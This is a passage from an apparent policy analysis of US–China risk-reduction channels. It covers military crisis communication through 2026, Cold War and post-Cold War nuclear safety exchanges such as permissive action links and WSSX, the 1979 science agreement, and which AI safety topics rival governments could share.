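Beijing also refused a meeting between Austin and Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, at a security conference in Singapore in June 2023. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons and did not lift the sanctions. Austin called the refusal unfortunate and stressed how much the two militaries needed to communicate (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China’s refusal to meet unfortunate*). That same week, a Chinese warship crossed the path of an American destroyer in a manoeuvre that the Americans called unsafe.

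### Why the two sides disagree about open channels

The United States argues that military channels should stay open when relations are bad, because accidents can still happen then and a collision is most dangerous when the two governments already distrust each other. Both Republican and Democratic administrations have held this view. At the policy talks in December 2025, an American official again supported "a wider range of military-to-military communications", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025).

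Beijing blames the United States for the encounters. After the near-collision of June 2023, it accused the United States of deliberately "provoking risk" by sending vessels near China's shores, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). Li Shangfu told the Singapore conference that foreign ships and aircraft should avoid such accidents by staying away. On this view, rules for safe encounters help the side that comes close, because they make surveillance less dangerous and may seem to concede that it is legitimate. American officials have said that their Chinese counterparts compare such measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

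This argument is coherent and resembles what insurers call moral hazard, in which people protected from a risk may take more of it. But American flights continued through the months without maritime talks, so withholding the talks did not deter them. Withholding them also leaves China's own crews in danger, as the death of a Chinese pilot in 2001 showed.

Beijing also treats military contact as dependent on the wider relationship. Zhou called military ties the most vulnerable part of relations between the two countries. In October 2026 a reporter asked China's defence ministry what the two militaries planned next. Its spokesman gave no plans and replied that diplomacy between the two presidents sets the direction for military relations. If talks are a reward for good political relations, suspending them is a convenient way to protest, because it does Beijing little harm, is visible at once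 and can be undone. Beijing had suspended talks after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, well before Pelosi's visit.

The Soviet Union behaved differently in 1980 partly because it wanted the same freedom of movement as the United States. China has had less reason to want it, since most encounters have taken place near its own coast. That may be changing, as China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships and has sent intelligence ships into the American economic zone, including one that watched an exercise off Hawaii in 2014. As China does more surveillance off foreign coasts, it has more to gain from rules that protect the ships doing it, but it has not yet changed its official position on the law.

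### From resumption to an unsigned memorandum

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume high-level military communication when they met in California in November 2023. Robertson (2024) reports in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* that the policy talks and the maritime meetings restarted in early 2024, and that Austin spoke with the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, that April. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after the summit. This improvement began before the maritime talks resumed, which suggests that Chinese pilots were responding to orders from above rather than to anything experts had worked out in a meeting.

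The recovery was uneven. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*), and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. This was a milder response than in 2022, because Beijing did not cancel the working-level talks, and the two militaries still held their annual maritime conference for that year.

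A year later, the Associated Press' *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after meeting Dong in Malaysia, had announced that the two countries would "establish" military-to-military channels and said that relations had "never been better". The announcement was odd because Washington and Beijing had already shared a telephone link for seventeen years. But Al Jazeera noted that CSIS had said in May that the two countries had no crisis management channels, which makes sense only if a line that either side may decline to use does not count as such a channel.

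In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). At the same summit, the presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

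The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, was the obvious body to prepare the memorandum. The two governments gave separate accounts of the meeting. The American account below is the Pentagon's readout, as relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), and the Chinese account is the defence ministry statement carried by Global Times (2026).

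| | American account, 4 November | Chinese account, 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the meeting | The "annual" meeting | The "4th" meeting |
| Heads of delegation | Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei | No names |
| Subjects | More channels for managing crises, and quicker ways to communicate | Carrying out what the presidents agreed, and avoiding misunderstanding |
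| Reported result | Agreement that practical communication measures are important | None |
| The memorandum | No mention | No mention |

The two accounts are consistent but have little in common beyond the date and place. The Pentagon described the meeting as a practical discussion of equipment and procedures. The Chinese ministry, which commented ten days later in reply to a reporter, described it as a step in carrying out the presidents' wishes and urged the Americans to "properly manage differences". The frequency of the meetings is also unclear. The two militaries first held talks under a similar name in October 2020, and if the Chinese numbering starts there, the "annual" group has missed several years.

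An outsider cannot tell from either account whether the officials discussed the text of the memorandum, which additional channels they meant, or whether anyone had asked for a call during the year and been refused. The 2015 procedure already provides for an annual review of the number of calls and notifications. Publishing that number would help the public judge whether the link works, and would not reveal what anyone said on it.

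The maritime talks followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, after a working group meeting in Hawaii in May. The Chinese navy said the two sides had candid discussions, reviewed the previous year under the rules of behaviour and considered ways to improve safety. It did not say how many encounters they reviewed or whether either side complained about any. Two official Chinese outlets reported the result differently within twenty minutes of each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) said the two sides "agreed on the agenda" for 2027, while China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) said they "exchanged ideas" about it. The difference probably comes from translation, but the 2027 agenda is the only concrete outcome in either report.

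The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November. According to a summary in the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources as saying that the two governments were trying to finish it before their presidents met in Shenzhen, but that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. If so, the usual roles had reversed, and Washington was delaying a channel it had long asked for.

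The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for the relationship of "strategic stability" they had proclaimed in May, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reviews the autumn's military contacts and mentions no signing of the plan. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December, and neither has published a draft. The existing procedure lets either side request an urgent call, so a new text will add little unless it commits the other side to answer.

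## Nuclear safety exchanges between rival governments

Nuclear safety is harder for rival governments to discuss than safety at sea. Two navies can agree on how close their ships may come without explaining how the ships work, but an engineer who explains how to keep a warhead from exploding by accident may also reveal something about its design. Governments have still sometimes wanted to make a rival's weapons safer, even weapons aimed at them, because an accident or a theft in the rival's arsenal could start a war or arm a terrorist group.

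### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The soldiers who hold the weapon cannot arm it until someone higher in the chain of command sends them the code. The lock guards against use by a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone.

President Kennedy wanted permissive action links (PALs) because the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for allied forces to use. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he decided to buy the devices for all weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", whether American or allied troops would use them.

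The Kennedy administration also wanted the Soviets to lock their nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in broad terms at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan, expecting his remarks to reach Moscow. He gave away little, because the early locks were fairly simple and a competent engineer who knew the idea could design one alone. The speech's effect is much less clear, because the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to keep tight control of its warheads and published almost nothing about how it did so.

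China later asked for more than the idea of permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with PALs. Agnew took the request to Washington. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused because they said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading is open to doubt. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to give weapons to anyone or help other countries acquire them, but China had been a nuclear power since 1964 and wanted help securing its weapons against unauthorized use.

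Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wrote with colleagues in 1994 that China might by then have had Russian help with permissive action links (PALs). If so, the U.S. refusal to share the technology did not keep it from China, and it deprived the United States of a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

### The exchange with Russia

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked side by side in 1988, when they measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviets worried that the American measuring cables might pick up signals that revealed something secret, and they struggled to explain the problem without disclosing the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which was not necessary for the measurement. Evgeny Avrorin, a leading Russian weapons scientist, recounts this in *A Roundtable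 Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a collection of participants' recollections.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to move and dismantle large numbers of warheads while its economy was collapsing. In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for talks on doing this safely. The American weapons laboratories reported the request to Washington and at first heard nothing back. Sandia, one of the laboratories, then set up a $1 million fund from its own weapons budget to start joint work. With the State Department's approval, six Americans met about thirty Russians in Yekaterinburg in July 1993, and by the end of September some forty small projects were under way.

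The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX) in December 1994. The *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information* (1994) covers three subjects:

- the safety and security of warheads, and of the materials in them, during dismantlement;
- protection of warheads "through external means", such as containers and guarded transport;
- published material about warhead design, and what the two countries should allow into print.

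On two of the three subjects, the two rival governments avoided discussing the inside of a working weapon. On the third, they shared the task of keeping design information from everyone else.

Scientists in WSSX could exchange only unclassified information, but either side could mark what it handed over as "sensitive". The recipient then had to limit the number of people who saw it and could not pass it to a third party without the sender's consent. These duties continued even if the agreement ended. A steering committee from the two countries' energy and defence ministries approved the programme by consensus, so each government could block any topic. Olga Vorontsova, of the Russian laboratory at Sarov, recalled three categories of information: what the two sides could never exchange, what only their specialists could see, and what anyone could see. WSSX mostly dealt with the second, so the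 two sides shared a good deal with each other but very little with the public.

One clear technical result came from a workshop in Sarov in June 2000, where American specialists described a way to dissolve explosive stuck to other warhead parts, a hazard when dismantling a weapon. The Russians replied that the United States had "given us a gift". Another project, begun in the 1990s, produced a Russian system for monitoring warheads inside their containers. Sandia tested it, and a Russian institute tested a similar American system. The Russian defence ministry later tried the Russian system in storage, on trucks and on trains at a site near St Petersburg, then used some of the technology at its own facilities.

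These results are more specific than most from standing dialogues, but the people who did the work reported them. An outsider can read the agreement and confirm that workshops took place. No public figures show whether Russian warheads had fewer accidents afterwards.

The programme had trouble when its work moved closer to the weapons themselves. When the governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added deliberately vague language on dismantlement. The laboratories then ran dozens of projects on how one country might confirm that the other was destroying warheads, but neither government has ever used the methods. Russian officials also refused a proposal for joint computer modelling of dismantlement. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, found that the wider set of US–Russian monitoring measures covered parts of both weapons complexes, with the "conspicuous exception of warhead facilities".

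WSSX expired in 2005, and the laboratories had finished the remaining work by 2009. Participants disagree about why the exchange ended. Several Americans blame the new topics and additional laboratories for drawing attention away from safety. Others point to tighter Russian security or to American demands about legal liability. Broader cooperation on securing Russian nuclear material lasted until November 2014, when Moscow said it would approve no new projects for 2015, according to Russia Matters.

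### The laboratory programme with China

Chinese scientists began visiting American laboratories in the 1970s, and the visits multiplied after the two governments signed a science agreement in January 1979. Some visitors worked on nuclear weapons. The Americans who went to China also had mixed motives. Five of them toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in June 1990. Two were weapons scientists from Los Alamos, and the other three were connected with foreign intelligence analysis.

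Hecker made two trips to China in 1994. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found security lax or missing. After talking with Chinese weapons scientists, he and his colleagues concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on warhead design to keep its warheads safe. His hosts talked freely, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but did not mention that their organization was testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week. He learned of the test only later.

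Hecker wanted to start with basic science and work up to weapon safety, a subject in which the Chinese had shown interest. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. He writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

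Within those limits, the two sides held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how to combine physical protection of nuclear material with controls on its handling and an exact count of it. A country needs all three to notice when a small amount goes missing, and none of them requires discussing how a warhead works.

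### The Cox Report

That same year the US House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. In its report, finished in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

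The New York Times put the story on its front page in March and said investigators suspected a scientist at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, two days later. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. According to Hecker, nobody has proved that the warhead details came from Los Alamos. The informant came forward a year before the first US–China workshop, so the workshops cannot have been the source, but the earlier visits could have been.

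A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more measured judgement in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably used it more to speed up its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, noting that they could be valuable for safety. Few people in Washington acted on this request, and American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact. The Chinese government broke off all relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

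An attempt to revive the cooperation failed because the two sides could not agree on the wording of a letter. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume work. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the Chinese weapons programme, required a letter from the Department of Energy stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The department's nuclear security chief, Linton Brooks, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian refused to give way because the Cox Report had humiliated him and his colleagues at home, where many people believed they had stolen their achievements. As in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the obstacle was a public admission, but this time neither government had a strong enough reason to give in.

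### The civil channel

Nuclear cooperation outside the weapons laboratories recovered sooner. American and Chinese specialists had worked on safeguards since 1984, when China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the American nuclear power regulator kept up its Chinese contacts during the scandal. In May 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration of ways to protect nuclear material at the Beijing institute used in 1998. Before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved security at eleven facilities holding radioactive materials and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites.

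In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security centre on the outskirts of Beijing. It opened on 18 March 2016 and trains people from China and the wider region. Hecker calls it one of the most modern centres of its kind, and it is the most visible result of the relationship. He writes in one place that the exchanges improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but in another that the Americans do not know how much the Chinese military adopted. The second statement is easier to believe, since the Americans had lost direct contact with the weapons laboratory.

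Critics see civil nuclear cooperation as a way for China to catch up. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that much of the Chinese nuclear industry's success came from systematically acquiring foreign technology. By contrast, Pan's *Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* argues that steady engagement served both countries and made the world safer. Both can be right, because the same cooperation may produce better reactors and better-guarded nuclear material.

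*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how experts from Stanford University and Chinese institutes also worked unofficially on nuclear and radiological terrorism from 2014 to 2020. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met at the Beijing centre for a Track 2 dialogue, but strategic competition had by then "derailed official engagement on nuclear security", according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that helped organize the meeting.

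### Ding's explanation

The United States shared safety methods with some rivals and withheld them from others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that the choice depended largely on the technology.

A rival may need little more than the idea to build a simple safety device. A complex device is harder to share because engineers have to fit it to a particular weapon, and much of what they need to know is "tacit", meaning that people learn it by working with those who already have it. Passing on that knowledge takes long and detailed contact, in which either side may reveal how its weapons work or how to defeat its locks. Ding, who compares four cases, thinks that rivals can still share it if their specialists have built up enough trust to know what they can safely discuss.

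| Case | What was at issue | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Early, simple PALs | The general idea |
| Russia, from 1994 | Safety of warheads in storage, transport and dismantlement | Unclassified technical detail and joint tests |
| China, 1990s | Advanced PALs and warhead safety | Ways to protect nuclear material, but no PALs |
| Pakistan, from 1998 | Advanced PALs | Later, equipment and training to guard sites, but no PALs |

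The history of PALs fits Ding's argument well. By the 1990s American engineers were building the locks deep into the warhead, so a useful explanation would have revealed far more than McNaughton's speech did. The Russian case also fits, because the scientists had known each other for years before they discussed dismantlement in detail. *The Human Dimension* (Kassianova and Hecker, 2023) also treats personal trust as essential to the exchanges.

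The obvious alternative explanation is domestic politics, and the end of the Chinese programme supports it. The technology for protecting nuclear material was the same in 1999 as in June 1998, and no more revealing, but the Cox Report had made any contact with Chinese weapons scientists politically dangerous in Washington and humiliating in Beijing. By 2005 the politics had improved enough for the two countries to hold a similar demonstration in the same place, with the Chinese weapons scientists playing only a small part.

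Politics does less to explain why Washington refused to share PALs with China. It refused in the early 1980s, when the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union, and again in the 1990s. Refusals in such different political climates suggest a more lasting concern, plausibly the danger of exposing weapon designs. But the officials who turned Agnew down cited a treaty, not the risk of exposure.

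Technology alone also does not easily explain why Washington discussed warhead safety with Russia and not with China. Trust may be part of the answer, as Ding suggests, but Hecker had good relations with the Chinese scientists and blames the American bureaucracy. His account also contains another reason, which is China's more limited testing experience. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had conducted about 45, so a hint that contained nothing new for a Russian designer might have saved a Chinese designer years of work. How much an explanation reveals therefore depends partly on what the listener already knows.

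Ding's argument explains which subjects were open to discussion better than it explains whether the discussions survived. Technology set the limit on what Washington would share, but politics determined who could attend and when the talks stopped. That political risk remains. Hecker writes that *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report on Chinese access to the Department of Energy's research, sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

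### Which AI safety topics could rivals share?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL precedent to AI. It argues that the United States may again want to keep a competitor safer in its own interest, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But technical help that makes Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to discuss procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents rather than technical matters.

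*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more open to technical work. It assesses four areas by whether a joint project would advance AI capabilities generally, give a rival dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create an opening for sabotage. The areas are verification methods, shared protocols, common research infrastructure, and evaluations of what AI systems can do. It finds verification and shared protocols the most promising.

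RAND's advice and the nuclear record both support the case for protocols, because a procedure can be useful without revealing much about the system it governs. The case for verification needs more caution. Research on it may be safe to share, but American and Russian scientists spent years developing ways to verify warhead dismantlement that their governments never used.

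## The US–China science and technology agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China science and technology agreement in January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. It covered nearly every field of science and brought more Chinese visitors to American weapons laboratories. The United States wanted closer ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and China wanted to catch up in science, where it lagged behind most developed countries.

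### How the agreement works

The agreement, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, has eleven short articles and sets up no research projects itself. It lists broad fields, including agriculture, health, energy and space, and leaves government agencies to write their own accords on subjects, funding and intellectual property. By late 2024 there were about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The American departments of agriculture, energy and health had the most.

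A joint commission, run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Chinese science ministry, plans and monitors the work. Under Article 10, it should ordinarily meet once a year, alternating between the two countries. The heads of the two offices have typically led a full meeting every second year and left the meetings in other years to their staff. Article 10 gives the commission no role in judging complaints, which was the main purpose of the US–Soviet arms control commission.

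The agreement runs for five years at a time and lapses unless both governments extend it. Under Article 11, its end does not affect the accords made under it, but agencies have tied some of them to its dates. According to the State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), the agreement expired on 26 October 2017, and three months later the two governments extended it retroactively and renewed the linked accords.

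Article 8 allows the participants to publish their results unless an accord provides otherwise. Scientists usually want to publish, so outsiders can check some of the results in medical journals, which they cannot do with a naval review.

### The folic acid study

The best-known result concerns neural tube defects, severe malformations of the brain and spine that form in the first month of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. In 1991 a British-led trial showed that a large daily dose of folic acid, a B vitamin, prevented most cases among women who had already had an affected pregnancy. It was less clear how well a small dose would protect women in general. Testing this required a huge number of pregnancies because the defects are rare, and northern China had some of the highest rates in the world.

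The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University studied whether folic acid prevents neural tube defects through a public health campaign that ran from 1993 to 1995 in parts of northern and southern China. Health workers asked women to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day from their premarital medical examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. The researchers compared women who had taken the pills with those who had not. They recorded all births at 20 weeks or later, including stillbirths and terminations, and every neural tube defect at any stage of pregnancy, according to a later analysis of the data, *Periconceptional folic acid supplementation and sex difference in prevention* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018).

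R. J. Berry, Z. Li and colleagues published the main results, which covered about 248,000 women, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999. The table gives neural tube defects per thousand pregnancies.

| Region | No folic acid | Folic acid around conception | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 4.8 | 1.0 | about 80% |
| South | 1.0 | 0.6 | about 40% |

The regions probably differed because of diet. *Folic acid supplements and perinatal mortality in China* also found more benefit in the north, and suggests that southerners were less likely to be short of folate because they were richer and ate more fresh vegetables.

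The researchers did not assign women to the two groups at random, and those who took the pills may have been more careful about their health in other ways. A later systematic review, *Effects of vitamin and mineral supplementation during pregnancy*, excluded the paper because of its design. But more careful habits are unlikely to explain a fall of four-fifths, especially given the result of the randomized British trial.

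Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy write in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* that this work "has helped to prevent millions of birth defects". They do not show how they reached that figure, and it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to the study. American health officials had already recommended the same dose to women in 1992, and in 1996 the government ordered manufacturers to add folic acid to enriched grain products, three years before the results appeared. The study gave that policy much stronger support. It may have mattered more in China, where the government began offering free supplements nationwide in 2009.

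The subject was also easy for rivals to work on together. The Americans had experience with this kind of research, the Chinese had the patients and health workers, and neither side had to reveal anything of military value.

### Influenza and clean energy

Influenza viruses change constantly, and new strains often appear in Asia, so vaccine makers elsewhere need samples from China. From 2004 the CDC helped China's national influenza centre build a surveillance network that grew to more than 400 laboratories and about 550 hospitals. In March 2013 the network faced a new bird flu virus, H7N9, which had begun to kill people in eastern China. Chinese scientists posted its genetic sequence on the day their government reported the first human cases, and the CDC had a live sample within two weeks.

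The sharing did not last. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that China had been withholding H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year. CSIS calls the influenza work critical to improving the seasonal vaccine, while critics cite the withheld samples as proof that China is an unreliable partner. Both views are fair, but they describe different years. The agreement made sharing easier when China was willing, but gave the United States no way to require it.

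The US–China Clean Energy Research Center, set up in 2009, was the agreement's most ambitious project outside health. Over ten years, more than a thousand people from American universities, national laboratories and companies took part in its work on subjects such as electric vehicles and coal. Officials on both sides praised it, and a former Chinese science minister called it a model project. Some American companies complained that its focus on products for sale gave away basic American technology and helped Chinese competitors, particularly in electric vehicles. These judgements are hard to reconcile because the officials counted technical advances, while the companies considered who would profit from them.

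### Covid-19

Cooperation failed when Covid-19 emerged. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by early January 2020, but the authorities told them not to publish without permission. A Shanghai scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, released a sequence on 11 January without approval. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The CDC had offered in early January to send a team, but American experts reached China only in mid-February, as part of a World Health Organization mission. According to the Congressional Research Service, China had already cut off American access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2019.

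The United States had also weakened its side of the channel. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's Beijing office had shrunk from about 47 people to 14 since January 2017. The losses included an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency and left in July 2019, when her post was about to end. The CDC said cutting the post had nothing to do with its failure to learn of the Covid-19 outbreak sooner.

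That is difficult to test. An American with trusted colleagues in the Chinese agency might have heard about the Wuhan cases some days earlier and better understood how serious they were. But she could not have made the authorities release a sequence they were withholding from everyone.

The 1979 agreement contains no duty to warn of an outbreak, so it would be unfair to call this a breach. Its Article 7 commits the parties only to "best efforts" to give access to data and materials, and only for joint activities. The duty to warn comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind both countries. Unlike the nuclear risk reduction centres, the health programmes had no agreed format for an urgent notice and no officer with standing authority to send one. They relied on personal contacts, which stopped being enough once the Chinese leadership treated the information as politically sensitive.

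### Objections and replies

Covid-19 strengthened an older complaint that China gets more out of the agreement than it gives. In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, while a reported 469 Americans were studying in China. China's 2021 Data Security Law has made it harder for foreigners to work with Chinese data. Supporters reply that American scientists have access only because of the agreement, including access to large groups of patients and to health studies that run for decades. Seligsohn and Kennedy add that the United States has much more to learn from China now than in 1979, and that cooperation lets Americans see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

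In 2017, American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the agreement that China had put to commercial use without any benefit to American partners, though this count does not show what the patents were worth. The agreement called for fair sharing of inventions, but a Chinese regulation favoured the Chinese side, because it gave ownership of any improvement to imported technology to the party that made it, usually the Chinese partner. The lawyer Mark Cohen explains in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) that the regulation outranked the agreement in Chinese law, so the science ministry that negotiated the agreement could not resolve the conflict. China revised the regulation in March 2019 because of a case the United States had brought at the World Trade Organization a year earlier, a change the agreement's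 joint commission was in no position to make.

The most serious objection to renewing the agreement is that it could help China's military. In 2024 the House select committee on China found that federal research money had helped Chinese work on hypersonic and nuclear weapons, AI and semiconductors. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the administration should under "no circumstances" renew the agreement. The committee's evidence, however, concerned partnerships with universities and federally funded researchers. The US government has always held that the agreement governed only its own work, so ending it would not have stopped those partnerships. Moolenaar's stronger argument is that renewal would have encouraged them, because Beijing read the agreement as endorsing scientific cooperation in general.

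VOA (2024) reported that the US government also worried about the safety of American scientists in China. China sometimes bans people from leaving the country, and researchers doing fieldwork there have little protection against these exit bans.

Roger Pielke of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supported keeping the agreement and wrote that its existence was "much more important than the exact particulars", according to The Washington Times (2024). That makes sense for an umbrella agreement that doesn't oblige anyone to start a project, though it also implies that the text requires little.

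### The Wolf Amendment

Congress had restricted part of the cooperation long before this debate. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman chairing the subcommittee that funded NASA and OSTP, added a clause to a spending law. It barred both agencies from using federal money to cooperate bilaterally with China unless Congress specifically authorized it. The clause shut China out of most joint work with NASA, although space was one of the fields named in 1979. It also affected how the agreement was run, because OSTP runs the American side of the joint commission.

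OSTP met Chinese officials that May anyway. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not control the president's conduct of diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in October that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Congress loosened the clause in later spending laws, and the agencies may now go ahead if they certify in advance that a contact will not transfer technology with security implications. In 2019, for instance, NASA coordinated with China on observing a Chinese landing site on the Moon. The commission survived the amendment, but each American contact now involved lawyers and congressional committees.

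### The 2024 protocol

The five-year term that followed the 2017 lapse ended on 27 August 2023. By then renewal was so contentious in Washington that the Biden administration agreed to only a six-month extension. The protocol for this extension, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023), is dated 31 August, four days after the term ended. A second six-month extension followed, and the agreement lapsed again in August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a protocol extending it for five years, backdated to 27 August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

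The new version covers only basic research between the two governments and excludes critical and emerging technologies, according to *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024). This rules out AI. Earlier versions also encouraged work between universities, students and companies, and work in the social sciences. American agencies must now get clearance within the government before starting a project.

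According to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, the State Department said the other changes set "guardrails" for researchers and strengthened provisions on "transparency and data reciprocity". The text is less demanding than that suggests, because its data annex sets up a way for the two governments to exchange data but lets agencies choose whether to use it.

Seligsohn and Kennedy quote two passages on researcher safety. The first, on prompt entry and exit and on access to places and data, appears almost word for word in the 1979 agreement. The second is new and says that neither party "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" anyone, or impose an exit ban, over work under the agreement. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for obligations, so China could argue that "should" does not bind it. An American diplomat can still cite the passage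 as agreed text if a scientist is stopped at the airport, but it does not cover university researchers whose projects fall outside the agreement.

Cohen's criticisms are the opposite of Moolenaar's. He thinks the protocol is too weak to help the people who need it, because private researchers are often more exposed than officials when relations are bad. He also points out that the protocol does not require the two sides to exchange information on patents arising from joint work. Without that information, it is hard to check whether the problem behind the 400 patents has continued. But he prefers this "narrow and weak bridge" to having no framework.

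### What has happened since

The State Department published the new text in April 2025. Three months later it abolished the office that negotiated and oversaw science agreements, laying off roughly 17 people, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. A spokesperson said the department had moved essential work elsewhere. Staff told FedScoop that some colleagues they had handed their duties to lost their jobs the same day.

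Funding has also become scarcer. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, stopped its grant recipients from passing funds to foreign collaborators. *Allies or Adversaries?* (Srdanovic, 2026) reports that the White House's budget request for 2027 proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's international office to $2.74 million, from $48 million in 2025. Congress would have to approve the cut, but the proposal is a fair guide to the administration's priorities. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to a list of institutions it accuses of problematic activities. According to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), the list now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese, and Beijing said it would hamper scientific exchange.

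There is no public sign that the joint commission met in 2025 or 2026. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), published in May by China's state broadcaster CGTN, reviewed the scientific contacts that had survived. It listed student visits, teaching seminars and unofficial dialogues, and said that exchanges continued in fields including public health, the environment and disaster prevention. It mentioned no commission meeting or project under the renewed agreement, though either would have supported its argument that scientific ties were alive. Xinhua's list of results from the September summit, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the new AI dialogue and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta but not the science agreement. The commission may have met privately, or agency staff may be working under older protocols without publicity, but a functioning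 programme would probably have left more public evidence.

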